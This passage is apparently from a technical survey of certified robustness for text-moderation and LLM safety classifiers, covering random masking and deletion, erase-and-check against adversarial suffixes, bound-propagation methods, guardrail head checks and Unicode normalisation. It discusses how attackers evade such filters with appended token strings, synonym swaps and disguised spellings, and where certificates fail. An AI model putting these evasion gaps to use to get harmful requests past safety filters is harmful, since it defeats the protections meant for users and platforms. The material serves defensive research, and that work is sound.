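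No choice of threshold helps much when a violation depends on one word. Suppose a single slur is the only objectionable part of the comment. The slur survives in a quarter of the copies, so a majority vote allows the comment. With a threshold of 10%, the system flags the comment but cannot certify it against even one altered word. The system should not certify it, because the perturbation set includes replacing the slur with "friend", which makes the comment harmless. A limit on the number of altered words counts that replacement and a misspelling of the slur as the same size of change.

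### An estimate in RanMASK's certificate

Zeng and colleagues use a less strict condition than the one derived above. They multiply Δ by a factor β, the probability that the classifier gives the winning label to a copy that contains at least one of the altered positions. The bound is valid with the true β for the words the attacker picks. But the defender does not know those words, so Zeng and colleagues estimate β by averaging over random choices, find that it is close to p, and use p instead.

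An attacker can choose the word that most affects the classifier. Suppose that each copy of a 20-word comment keeps five words at random, and that the classifier flags every copy containing one particular word and 60% of the others. It then flags 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70% of the copies. RanMASK estimates the share after one alteration as 0.70 − β × 0.25. With β set to 0.70, the estimate is 52.5%, so RanMASK certifies the comment. But changing that one word can lower the share to 45%, which is below half, so the comment passes. Setting β to 1 gives the strict proof, under which the bound is 45% and the comment is correctly left uncertified.

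The published medians therefore depend partly on an estimate. On AG News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, RanMASK certified at least half of the texts against five altered words when it masked 90% of the words in each text. Accuracy was 91.1% at that masking rate and 96.2% at 40%. For a 38-word item with four words kept, certifying against five altered words requires 90.2% of the vote under the estimate and 94.6% under the strict proof, so some of these items may be provably certified against only four.

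On SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, the median was two words, and reaching it lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%. Training failed at a masking rate of 90%. Zeng and colleagues explain that the sentiment of a sentence often depends on a few words, which heavy masking removes from most copies. Heavy masking may well cause the same problem with abusive comments.

*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search ranking models, where attackers alter a few words in a document to change its position in the results.

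### Deleting words at random

A masking certificate no longer holds if the attacker adds a single word, because the two texts then differ in length. Random deletion solves this by removing words without leaving a placeholder. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method for malware detection, where the input is a sequence of bytes. It certified files against edits of up to 128 bytes without a significant loss of detection accuracy. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to text and to more than two categories.

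Each word is deleted independently with probability q. As before, p is the share of the original text's copies that the classifier flags, and p′ is the same share for the altered text.

- If the attacker inserts r words, the random deletion removes all of them with probability qʳ, and what remains is an ordinary random copy of the original. So p′ is at least qʳ × p.
- If the attacker deletes r words, the argument runs the other way. With probability qʳ, a copy of the original has lost those same words and is an ordinary random copy of the altered text. The unflagged share can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1/qʳ, and p′ is at least 1 − (1 − p)/qʳ.
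- If the attacker replaces r words, both the old and the new words disappear with probability qʳ, and the remaining copies match. The vote can change only in the other copies, so p′ is at least p − (1 − qʳ).

With a deletion rate of 90% and a vote of 99%, these bounds certify six insertions, 37 deletions or six replacements. Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case for any mixture of edits, which gives a certificate in edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If p₁ is a lower bound on the leading category's share and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the certified radius is

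R = log_q( (2 + p₂ − p₁)/2 ), rounded down to a whole number.

When the only choices are to flag or allow, p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes log_q(1.5 − p₁). Even a unanimous vote gives at most log_q(0.5), which rounds down to 3 edits at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. A rate of 50% certifies nothing in practice, since a radius of one requires p₁ to be exactly 1.

An edit here means a change to one whole word, because the experiments split texts at spaces. Misspelling a word counts as one edit no matter how many letters change. Splitting "idiot" into "id iot" counts as two edits, a substitution and an insertion. The same proof works for single characters if the system deletes characters instead of words.

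### Results for spam and news

Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on five datasets. Spam Assassin contains emails labelled as spam or legitimate, while LUN and SatNews contain reliable news alongside unreliable or satirical news. Each of the last three columns covers one deletion rate and gives ordinary accuracy in per cent, then the median certified radius in words.

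| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam Assassin | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 / 6 | 97.8 / 10 | 84.2 / 25 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2 | 98.3 / 6 | 96.1 / 10 | 86.9 / 19 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2 | 93.2 / 5 | 92.1 / 8 | 85.8 / 16 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5 | 88.3 / 2 | 85.6 / 3 | 68.0 / 6 |
| AG News | 38 | 94.8 | 91.7 / 3 | 87.8 / 3 | 25.1 / 0 |

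A median radius of 6 means that certified accuracy at six edits is at least 50%. For Spam Assassin and LUN, the median radii at a 90% deletion rate equal the largest radius the formula allows, so the typical vote is nearly unanimous. Raising the rate to 95% does not reduce the spam filter's accuracy and increases its median radius to ten words, although the classifier receives only about 11 words of an average email.

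IMDB texts are similar in length but have much smaller certified radii. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the influence of single words on sentiment, whereas signs of spam and unreliable news appear throughout a text. AG News items are short, so a deletion rate of 99% usually leaves no words, and accuracy falls to 25%, which is chance for four topics.

Both findings matter for platform comments, which are often short and may break a rule in one phrase. At a deletion rate of 90%, a 20-word comment keeps two words on average, and 12% of its copies are empty. None of the studies of masking, synonym swapping and deletion described here tested abusive comments, and the results for spam are probably better than those for abusive comments would be.

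The deletion method also resists known attacks. TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms, cut the unprotected spam filter's accuracy from 97.6% to 36.2%, but it cut the smoothed filter's accuracy only from 97.2% to 95.5%. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it took longer than ten minutes. Smoothing slows attacks, so part of the advantage may come from the time limit.

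Certifying one email with 5,000 copies took 3.3 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 13.9 seconds for masking, because the shortened copies are faster to process. Zargarbashi and colleagues also applied their quick test, with its average guarantee, to this certificate.

### A deletion rate that depends on length

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable, so using one deletion rate for all texts certifies fewer edits to long texts than is possible. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length so that roughly the same number of words survives in every long text. If the filter keeps 22 words on average, a 220-word email has a deletion rate of 90% and can be certified against at most six replaced words. A 400-word email has a rate of 94.5%, which raises the maximum to 12.

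An attacker can change the deletion rate by adding or removing words, as an attacker on images could change a noise level that depends on the image, and the proof has to account for this. The rate depends only on the text's length, so for each radius the algorithm can go through every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, calculate the new length and rate, and find the lowest possible vote. It stops at the first radius where some combination could overturn the decision.

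On four datasets, including Spam Assassin and LUN, the mean certified radius was on average more than 50% larger than with the fixed-rate and masking methods. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long texts, so they would help an email filter more than a filter for short comments.

### Guarantees in embedding distance

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, name content moderation as a use of text classification and aim to cover four operations: replacing words with synonyms, and reordering, inserting and deleting words. A language model first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for related words. Text-CRS adds noise to these embeddings and to the word order, and it measures each operation differently.

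| Operation | Random change | What the radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Noise on the embeddings that favours close synonyms | Sum of absolute changes to the embeddings |
| Reordering | Random reordering | Total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | Random reordering and Gaussian noise on the embeddings | Places moved and L2 change to the embeddings |
| Deletion | Random reordering and random blanking of words | Places moved and number of words blanked |

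The guarantees for substitution and insertion are therefore measured partly or wholly in embedding distance. To use them, an operator has to know how far a word lies from the one it replaces. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five published attacks, whose changes are often small in embedding distance.

Huang and colleagues found that these certificates usually cannot cover even one arbitrary word edit. If an attacker deletes the first word of a 20-word text, the other 19 words each move forward one place, and the resulting blank moves from the front to the end, another 19 places. The total is 38, but the largest reordering radius that Text-CRS can certify for this text is 20. For a text of n words, deleting the first word gives a total of 2(n − 1) and the limit is n, so the certificate cannot cover every possible one-word deletion if the text has more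 than two words. Insertions are harder still to cover because the L2 radii are smaller than the distance between the two most dissimilar words. The certificates are still valid, but they cover only some edits, such as inserting a word near the end that resembles the one it displaces.

### Erase-and-check

An attacker who wants a chatbot to answer a harmful request may leave the request unchanged and add a string of tokens that makes the safety filter miss it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence against this attack that needs no voting. The procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on every version of it with up to m tokens erased, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these.

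Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker adds at most m tokens to it. One of the erased versions lacks exactly the added tokens, so it is P. Because the filter flags P, the system flags the altered prompt. Which versions the system must check depends on where the attacker may add tokens.

- For a suffix at the end of the prompt, the system erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to m.
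- For a block inserted anywhere, it erases every run of up to m neighbouring tokens.
- For tokens scattered through the prompt, it erases every possible set of up to m tokens.

The number of checks grows slowly for a suffix and explosively for scattered tokens. For a received prompt of 20 tokens, the counts, including the check of the prompt itself, are:

| Most tokens erased (m) | Suffix | One block | Scattered |
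|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 58 | 1,351 |
| 6 | 7 | 106 | 60,460 |

Kumar and colleagues built one filter by instructing Llama 2, a general language model, to judge prompts, and another by training DistilBERT, a much smaller model. On one graphics card, the DistilBERT filter took 0.3 seconds to check a safe prompt when erasing blocks of up to 30 tokens. When erasing scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.6 seconds for up to four and 28 seconds for up to six.

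The certified detection rate equals the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, whatever m is. It was 92% for Llama 2 on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and 100% for DistilBERT on 120 of them. With a sample of 120, a true rate as low as 97.5% is still plausible. Without the erasing step, an attack that added 20 tokens made the same DistilBERT filter label every harmful prompt safe.

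Erase-and-check certifies more than a majority vote could because it protects only the decision to flag. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the prompt and its m shortened versions could certify a suffix of at most m/2 tokens, and often a much shorter one. Erase-and-check in effect lowers the voting threshold to a single flagged version, and it checks every version because a random sample could miss the only one that is flagged.

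### False alarms from erased versions

Each extra check is another chance to wrongly flag a harmless prompt. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 filter wrongly flagged about 3% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT filter about 2%. DistilBERT's rate was 1.7% (two of 120 prompts) for blocks of up to 30 tokens and 0.8% (one of 120) for up to six scattered tokens. Llama 2 got worse faster as the number of checks grew, probably because Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT to treat shortened versions of safe prompts as safe.

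These rates may be lower than those on real traffic. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, which average about 14 tokens and ask for things like an explanation of supply and demand. Few such prompts become harmful when words are erased, but "How do I build a bomb shelter" becomes a request for help building a bomb when the last word is erased. A better filter would not solve this, because the guarantee requires the system to flag every prompt made by adding up to m tokens to a flagged request, even if the added tokens make it harmless.

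The certificate also does not cover changes to the request itself. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who replaces one word of the request or uses a role-play story of several hundred words. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the original request for future work.

They also tested faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of attacked prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in less than 0.03 seconds each. The sample includes the exact original request only about 30% of the time, so erasing part of the added string must usually be enough to break this attack. An attacker who knows about the defence could look for strings that still work when shortened.

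### Certified prompt filters in 2025 and 2026

Few certified filters for harmful prompts seem to have followed. The newer deletion methods would work with a prompt filter as the base classifier, but their experiments use spam, news and reviews. Kezins and colleagues' guardrail certificate covers a classifier's internal values, so it does not translate into a number of edited words.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence that applies randomised smoothing to prompts, guarantees robustness to changes in the input but not to different ways of expressing the same intent. The objection applies to every edit-distance certificate. Huang and colleagues concede in *AdaptDel* that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A paraphrase of a ten-word request may change eight of its words, which is more than any of these methods can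 certify for a text that short.

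## What can bound methods prove about a toxicity classifier?

Bound methods certify a text classifier without random sampling, by calculating how far any permitted change could move its score. They work on small networks trained for certification. In the result closest to moderation, a tiny transformer that detects toxic comments was certified on half of 50 sentences. For guardrail classifiers built on larger language models, researchers have checked only the final layer, and every model they tried failed the worst-case check. Another method covers inserted and deleted characters, but only for simple convolutional networks, and few of its certificates extend beyond two edits.

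### Boxes around words

Interval bounds need a range for every input value. For text, these ranges can come from word embeddings, since words themselves have no obvious range. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allow the attacker to replace each word with any of up to eight similar words, and draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the original word and its substitutes. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with "awful" at (0.8, 0.3), "terrible" at (0.9, 0.1) and "dreadful" at (0.6, 0.2). The box would run from 0.6 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. IBP then carries one box per word through the network, as it does with pixel ranges.

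The certificate covers every combination of substitutions, even if the attacker replaces every word. For the median film review in the IMDB collection, that is about 10³¹ texts.

A simpler defence would give all interchangeable words the same embedding, so that swapping them doesn't change the classifier's output. Jia and colleagues found that this destroys too much information, because chains of similar words connect words with opposite meanings. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 would end up in a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

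Boxes avoid this problem but also contain points that match no word, such as (0.6, 0.1) in the example, which loosen the bounds. Jia and colleagues therefore train an extra layer that rearranges the embeddings before they draw the boxes, so that similar words fit into smaller boxes. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the IMDB reviews they used for tuning.

### Limiting the number of substitutions

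A box works badly when the attacker may change only a few symbols but may choose which ones. Each position needs its own box because any position might change, and together the boxes allow all of them to change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, use a tighter shape called a simplex. (This is a different Huang from the one behind the deletion methods.)

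Let x be the embeddings of the original text, and let D₁ and D₂ be the changes that two separate substitutions make to them. The text with both substitutions is x + D₁ + D₂, which is the midpoint between x + 2D₁ and x + 2D₂. In general, a shape with corners at x and at x + δD, for each possible substitution D, contains every text with up to δ substitutions. The shape has only one corner per possible substitution, plus x, while the number of texts grows exponentially with δ. The first layer's extreme values over this shape occur at the corners, so the computer evaluates the layer there and uses ordinary intervals for the rest of the network.

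The table gives both papers' results in per cent. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and SST contains film-review sentences like those in SST2.

| Task and permitted changes | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, any number of words | 89 | 81 | 74.2 |
| SNLI, any number of words | 83 | 79 | 72.7 |
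| SST, up to 3 words | 84.8 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| SST, up to 3 characters | 79.8 | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| AG News, up to 2 characters | 89.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 |

The last three certified accuracies come from running the network on every permitted text, up to 1.4 million versions of one sentence. Huang and colleagues report that interval bounds certify a comparable share with two runs per sentence.

Exhaustive checking also showed that testing with attacks can overstate robustness. A network trained on attacked SST sentences withstood a standard attack of up to three character changes on 74.9% of sentences, but the exhaustive check found that only 25.8% were safe from all such changes. One change the attack missed was "seen" to "sern".

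A determined user could make a much wider range of changes than those permitted. Each character can be replaced only with one neighbouring character on an American keyboard, so the guarantee covers accidental typos better than deliberate disguises such as "1diot". The word-level guarantees, like SAFER's smoothing certificates, depend on lists of substitute words.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

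These networks were shallow, while most current text classifiers are transformers, which stack many attention layers. An attention layer multiplies pairs of word vectors to get relevance scores, uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and averages the vectors using these weights.

Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for each of these operations. To bound a product, the computer multiplies the end points of the two ranges in all four combinations and keeps the lowest and highest results. To find a word's largest possible weight, it combines that word's highest score with the lowest scores of all the other words.

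The interval rules are sound, but they don't account for how values depend on each other. Suppose a text has two words, each with a value of 1 and a relevance score between −1 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average is always 1. The interval rules let each weight vary separately between 0.12 and 0.88, which gives an average between 0.24 and 1.76. Multiplying related values also loosens the bounds. For example, the product rule gives a range from −1 to 1 for the square of a number between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative.

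Adding one attention layer lowers certified accuracy only slightly if the network is trained with the bounds. On SNLI, Jia and colleagues reached 72.4% certified accuracy with an attention model and 72.7% with a simpler one. The bounds become looser with depth, as they do in image networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied interval bound propagation to BERT and did not get a usable certificate.

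Methods with tighter bounds can verify somewhat deeper transformers. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) recount in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* that a 2020 verifier based on linear bounds could handle at most two altered words, while a 2021 verifier based on zonotopes could handle longer sentences with changes to every word. Chen and colleagues apply zonotopes to toxicity classification.

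### A certified toxicity transformer

A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. Like linear bounds but unlike intervals, zonotopes keep track of which values vary together. For softmax and other nonlinear steps, the verifier must enclose the true result in a larger zonotope, so some error still builds up.

Chen and colleagues design the embeddings so that small zonotopes contain the substitutions they care about. The procedure has four steps.

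1. Train the embeddings on pairs of words. A related pair adds a penalty proportional to the distance between its two embeddings, while an unrelated pair adds a penalty only if it is closer than a set margin. Toxic terms therefore end up close together.
2. Freeze the embeddings and train a transformer on top of them to separate toxic comments from neutral ones.
3. For each sentence, search for the largest radius ε at which the verifier can still prove the decision, when every coordinate of every word's embedding may change by up to ε.
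4. Find the 50 nearest neighbours of each common toxic term and take the largest distance, δ, from any term to one of its neighbours. The sentence gets a certificate if ε is at least δ.

The transformer has three blocks (each an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network) and an accuracy of 95%. It received certificates for 25 of 50 sentences (50%). Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 36% to 64%. The paper calls the sentences held-out test data in one place but elsewhere describes sentences drawn from the training set. The 50 sentences appear to include equal numbers of toxic and neutral ones, so the certified share is not a detection rate for toxic comments.

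The certified radii range from 0.00037 to 0.0063, while the embedding values span 1.70, so even the largest radius is less than 0.4% of the span. The threshold δ must be about 0.0045, because 25 of the radii are above that value. Most radii lie close to the threshold, so the reported share of sentences with a certificate is sensitive to it. The share would be 70% at a threshold of 0.0040 and 24% at 0.0050.

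### Which substitutions does the certificate cover?

The threshold depends on the list of 50 neighbours. Chen and colleagues print the full list for one common insult. It includes other insults, but also "shy", "pack", an exclamation mark, an opening bracket and the blank symbol that fills unused space at the end of a text. Requiring the decision to stay the same after a swap for any of these makes the certificate needlessly hard to get. The classifier may also have to make the wrong decision to be certified, since replacing the only insult in a comment with a bracket could make the comment harmless.

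The list may also leave out words that attackers use. Chen and colleagues give "azzhole" for "arse" as an example of an evasion their approach should catch. But the transformer splits words outside its vocabulary into several fragments, so a misspelling can turn one embedding into three. The certificate covers changes to the embeddings in a fixed number of positions, so it applies to a misspelling only if the number of fragments stays the same and each new fragment's embedding lies within the radius.

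Within those limits the guarantee is broad, because it holds even if the attacker changes every word at once. Unlike an edit-distance certificate, it restricts how far each word moves in the embedding space rather than how many words change. That is a sensible choice for moderation if the embeddings place disguised insults next to the originals, which requires keeping the training lists up to date.

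The special embeddings are essential for certification. A companion experiment used the same method to test whether a model that predicts salaries gives the same answer when gendered words change. With ordinary embeddings, "male" and "female" were 0.76 apart and every sentence failed certification. After the special training, the two words were 0.0003 apart, and a model with eight blocks was certified on 90% of 50 sentences.

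Training on altered text can also increase the share of sentences that receive certificates. Chen and colleagues trained a second pair of toxicity models, both 91% accurate. The ordinary model received no certificates, while the one trained on comments with many words replaced by synonyms received them for 44% of sentences.

Depth may be the main obstacle to certifying larger models. Chen and colleagues tested its effect only on the salary task, where the certified share fell from 90% with eight blocks to 12% with ten, while accuracy stayed at 88%. The ten-block model was also trained with much less dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), so depth may not explain the whole fall. Because the verifier is incomplete, the result also doesn't prove that the ten-block model is less robust.

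All these models are tiny, with eight numbers in each embedding compared with 768 in the standard version of BERT. Chen and colleagues left BERT out because they considered it intractable to verify.

### Checking only the last layer of a guardrail

Kezins and colleagues avoid the problem of depth by leaving the transformer out of the proof. A guardrail classifier turns a text into a final list of numbers x, called its representation, and the last layer, or head, computes

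score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of totals.

One method is to collect the representations of 10,000 toxic texts and draw a box around them, rotated to fit as tightly as possible. Interval bounds, which are exact for a single linear layer, then give the lowest score the classifier's linear head assigns to any point in the box. This minimum is at the corner where every coordinate lowers the score as much as it can. If it is above the threshold, the head flags every point in the box.

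Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on a general safety dataset. They built the boxes from toxic texts in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements. They tried a single box, then one box around each cluster of representations. Every configuration failed for all three classifiers, both at the threshold that best balanced missed toxic texts against false alarms and at a threshold low enough to catch every toxic text in a test sample.

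They also fitted a Gaussian mixture to the representations, modeling them as one or more overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The head's total then follows a mixture of ordinary bell curves, so they could calculate the probability that a random draw's total exceeds the threshold. The table gives the results at the balanced threshold and each classifier's recall (the share of toxic texts it flagged) on 100 test texts.

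| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 texts | Box check | Mixture probability | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | failed | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | failed | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | failed | 80% | 100% |

### What the failed boxes prove

The column of lowest scores shows why the single boxes had to fail. Each box contains all 10,000 representations, and at least one of them scores below the threshold. Running the classifier on the same texts would have revealed the errors without any verification. Kezins and colleagues correctly cite these misclassified texts as evidence that the failures reflect real errors, but the proof adds nothing to that evidence.

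The case of the clustered boxes is less clear. The clustering method can leave isolated texts out of every cluster, so the misclassified texts may not lie in any box. The paper gives one verdict per configuration, and a single failing box would presumably make the whole configuration fail.

A box could also fail even if the classifier flagged every text used to build it. Suppose the representations followed a bell curve with the same spread in each of 768 directions, and the head's weights followed a bell curve too. Each side of the box would be nearly four standard deviations from the centre. The worst corner combines the extremes of all 768 directions, so its weighted total would be about 85 standard deviations below the average, while the lowest total for any actual text would be only about four below. Real representations vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes the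 difference smaller, but the worst corner may still be a point that no text can produce.

A box that passed would also be hard to interpret, because the proof could leave out most new toxic texts. Kezins and colleagues built Llama's single box from 9,900 toxic texts and tested it on 100 others from the same collection. The box's recall was only 23%, although the classifier flagged all 100 texts. Dividing the representations into clusters raised the box recall to 28% at most.

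Kezins and colleagues attribute the low figure to the way Llama spreads toxic texts over a wide region, but much of it is due to the number of dimensions. A new text falls outside the box if its value in any direction is higher or lower than all previous values. After 9,900 texts, the chance of this is 2 in 9,901 per direction. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 directions, so if they varied independently, only 44% of new texts would fall inside, however compact the region. The same calculation for 768 directions gives 86%, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues measured for GPT-2.

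GPT-2's box, by contrast, includes too much. Its reported precision of 56% means that roughly half of the 100 harmless test texts were also inside it. A proof that the head flags everything in the box would also prove that it wrongly flags those harmless texts.

### A probability is not a worst case

Kezins and colleagues call the mixture figures probabilistic certificates. The probability in these certificates describes toxic texts drawn at random from a fitted distribution, but an attacker doesn't choose texts at random. It therefore differs from the failure probability in randomised smoothing, which holds for whatever input the attacker picks.

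A classifier can miss a text even when its mixture probability is 100%. BERT reaches that probability at the lower threshold of 0.13, but one of the texts used to fit the mixture scores only 0.070 and gets past the classifier.

The figures are better read as estimates of recall, though doubtful ones. For BERT and Llama, they are 31 and 20 percentage points below the recall measured on the test texts. This may be because the 100 test texts are easier to classify than the 10,000 used for fitting, or because the Gaussian mixtures fit badly. Llama's mixture leaves out correlations between coordinates, because 10,000 texts were too few to estimate them all. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above the threshold would estimate recall without a fitted distribution.

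The more basic limit is that nothing connects the boxes or the mixtures to changes in a text. Changing one word may move the representation a long way, and finding out how far would require bounds through the whole transformer. No one can turn a failing point in the box back into a text either, so the method doesn't give the operator new examples to fix. It does check the head quickly and exactly, and that check could become one part of a full proof if someone found usable bounds for the layers below it.

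### Certifying character edits in one pass

Boxes, simplices and zonotopes all need a text with a fixed number of positions, so they cannot handle inserted or deleted characters. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, solve this with a Lipschitz constant for edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance). They calculate a number G such that one inserted, deleted or substituted character can change the lead of the winning category over another by at most G. If the lead is m, the certified radius is

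m/G, rounded down to a whole number.

With more than two categories, the smallest such radius counts.

Edit distance compares strings of characters, but the inner layers of a network contain lists of vectors, so the method needs a matching distance for lists that may differ in length. This distance is the smallest total change that turns one list into the other. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's magnitude. The proof then traces the effect of a single edit through the network.

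- In the embedding layer, an edit costs at most M, which is either the length of the longest character embedding or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- A convolutional layer slides a filter along the text. Each character passes through every position of the filter, so the layer can multiply the distance by at most the sum of the sizes of the filter's weight matrices.
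- ReLUs and the final addition over all positions do not increase the distance.
- The last layer multiplies it by the size of the difference between the two categories' weights.

G is the product of these factors. If M is 1, the matrices of a three-position filter have sizes 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which sum to 2, and the last factor is 0.4, then G = 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A text with a lead of 2.0 then has a certified radius of 2, because 2.0/0.8 is 2.5, which rounds down to 2.

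Ordinary training makes G far too large. On SST-2, it ranged from 129 to 2,850, depending on how the paper measures vectors, and no sentence received a certificate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its factor during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. In the same experiment, this lowered accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%.

The next table gives results in per cent for the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit on each dataset. The last column is exact because it comes from running the network on every text one edit away.

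| Dataset | Accuracy | Certified at 1 edit | Certified at 2 edits | Exact result at 1 edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 62.1 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 45.2 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 31.4 | 5.9 | 67.4 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 92.0 |

The Fake-News figures come from 50 articles. On 1,000 articles, a network with 95.9% accuracy had a certified accuracy of 24.1% at five edits and 4.3% at ten. Within AG News and SST-2, longer texts were also easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them, so short comments are again harder to certify.

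The method's main advantage is speed. It took about 0.01 seconds to certify an AG News item, while the exact check took 29 seconds and covered up to 85,686 versions of an item. Interval bounds adapted to insertions and deletions took slightly longer than the exact check and certified only 29.1% of items. An operator who wants a guarantee against a single edit could run the exact check on any classifier, but the number of versions to check grows exponentially with the number of edits.

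Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that their method did better than random deletion on AG News, with 38.8% against 4.6% at one edit, and worse on SST-2, with 14.6% against 22.4% for the same type of network. But they applied deletion to their own small networks, which apparently had not been trained on texts with 90% of the characters missing. With RoBERTa, deletion reached a median of three whole-word edits on AG News, and replacing a whole word usually takes several character edits. Deletion is therefore much stronger when the operator can run the classifier thousands of times per text.

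The experiments in the table use networks with one convolutional layer, and adding layers reduced both accuracy and certified accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name two obstacles to certifying transformers this way. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so its output can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. Most transformers also read tokens instead of characters, so the proof would need a limit on how much one edited character can change the token sequence.

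## Can a different text encoding raise the guarantee?

A moderation system can make some alterations harmless by undoing them before it classifies a text. If this first step turns every variant of a comment into the same string, the classifier has to give them all the same decision. This guarantee requires no sampling and holds for any number of such changes, but the classifier can no longer distinguish texts that the step merges. Two recent methods shorten or thin out the text, but their proofs do not support the certified radii reported for large language models.

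### Guarantees from normalisation

Let N be the first step and f the classifier behind it, so that the system's decision on a text x is f(N(x)). If N(x') = N(x) for every x' in the perturbation set, then

f(N(x')) = f(N(x)).

This holds for any f, including a language model far too large to verify.

Converting everything to lower case is the simplest example. A comment with 100 letters has 2¹⁰⁰ versions that differ only in capitalization, and the system treats them all alike.

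Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows the same text to be written in several ways. "Ç", for example, can be one character or a C followed by a separate cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines rules that convert such variants to a single form. NFC merges only different codes for the same character. NFKC also turns full-width letters, circled digits and superscripts into ordinary ones, so an insult typed in full-width letters reaches the classifier in plain letters.

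Neither rule changes "1diot", because both leave basic English letters, digits and punctuation as they are. They also keep the Latin "a" separate from the Cyrillic letter that looks identical, so an operator needs another table for look-alikes.

Lowercasing merges "US" with "us", and NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text because it may remove distinctions that affect meaning.

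The system must also normalise text after joining it, because joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised. This happens, for instance, if the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a combining circumflex. A filter that normalises a user's messages one by one and then joins them can therefore still receive two versions of the same text.

Normalisation can weaken a certificate that counts edits. NFKC expands the single character "ﬃ" into three letters. If a certificate covers three character edits to the normalised text, an attacker can reach that limit by replacing one letter of the upload with this character. As with image encoders, the operator has to convert the radius before applying it to the upload.

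### What merging costs

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who may apply permitted changes as often as they like. It uses a graph in which each input is a point and each permitted change is a line between points. A classifier is robust on every input only if it gives all the points in each connected group the same label.

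Such groups can become very large. If an attacker may change one letter at a time without limit, "hate" can become "late", then "lake", then "like", so a fully robust classifier has to treat all four words alike.

The best possible accuracy after merging is the share of inputs whose correct label is the most common one in their group. Suppose one group makes up 1% of a platform's traffic, with 0.6% of traffic allowed and 0.4% banned. Any classifier that receives only the merged form gets at least 0.4% of all traffic wrong.

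Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, by the same team, proves that merging inputs does not lower the best achievable accuracy under attack if the attacker can turn each input into the others. For example, an attacker can type either "US" or "us", so if two texts differ only in this way and need different labels, no classifier can be both correct and robust on them.

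Merging texts works less well when an attacker's changes go in only one direction. Suppose an attacker can add words but not remove them. "I will" can become "I will hurt you" or "I will call you", but neither sentence can become the other. Merging all three would force the same label on a threat and a harmless message, while a better classifier would label both sentences correctly and give up robustness only on the fragment "I will". For one-way changes, Wang and colleagues suggest training on attacked examples, which doesn't prove robustness.

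### Robust Encodings

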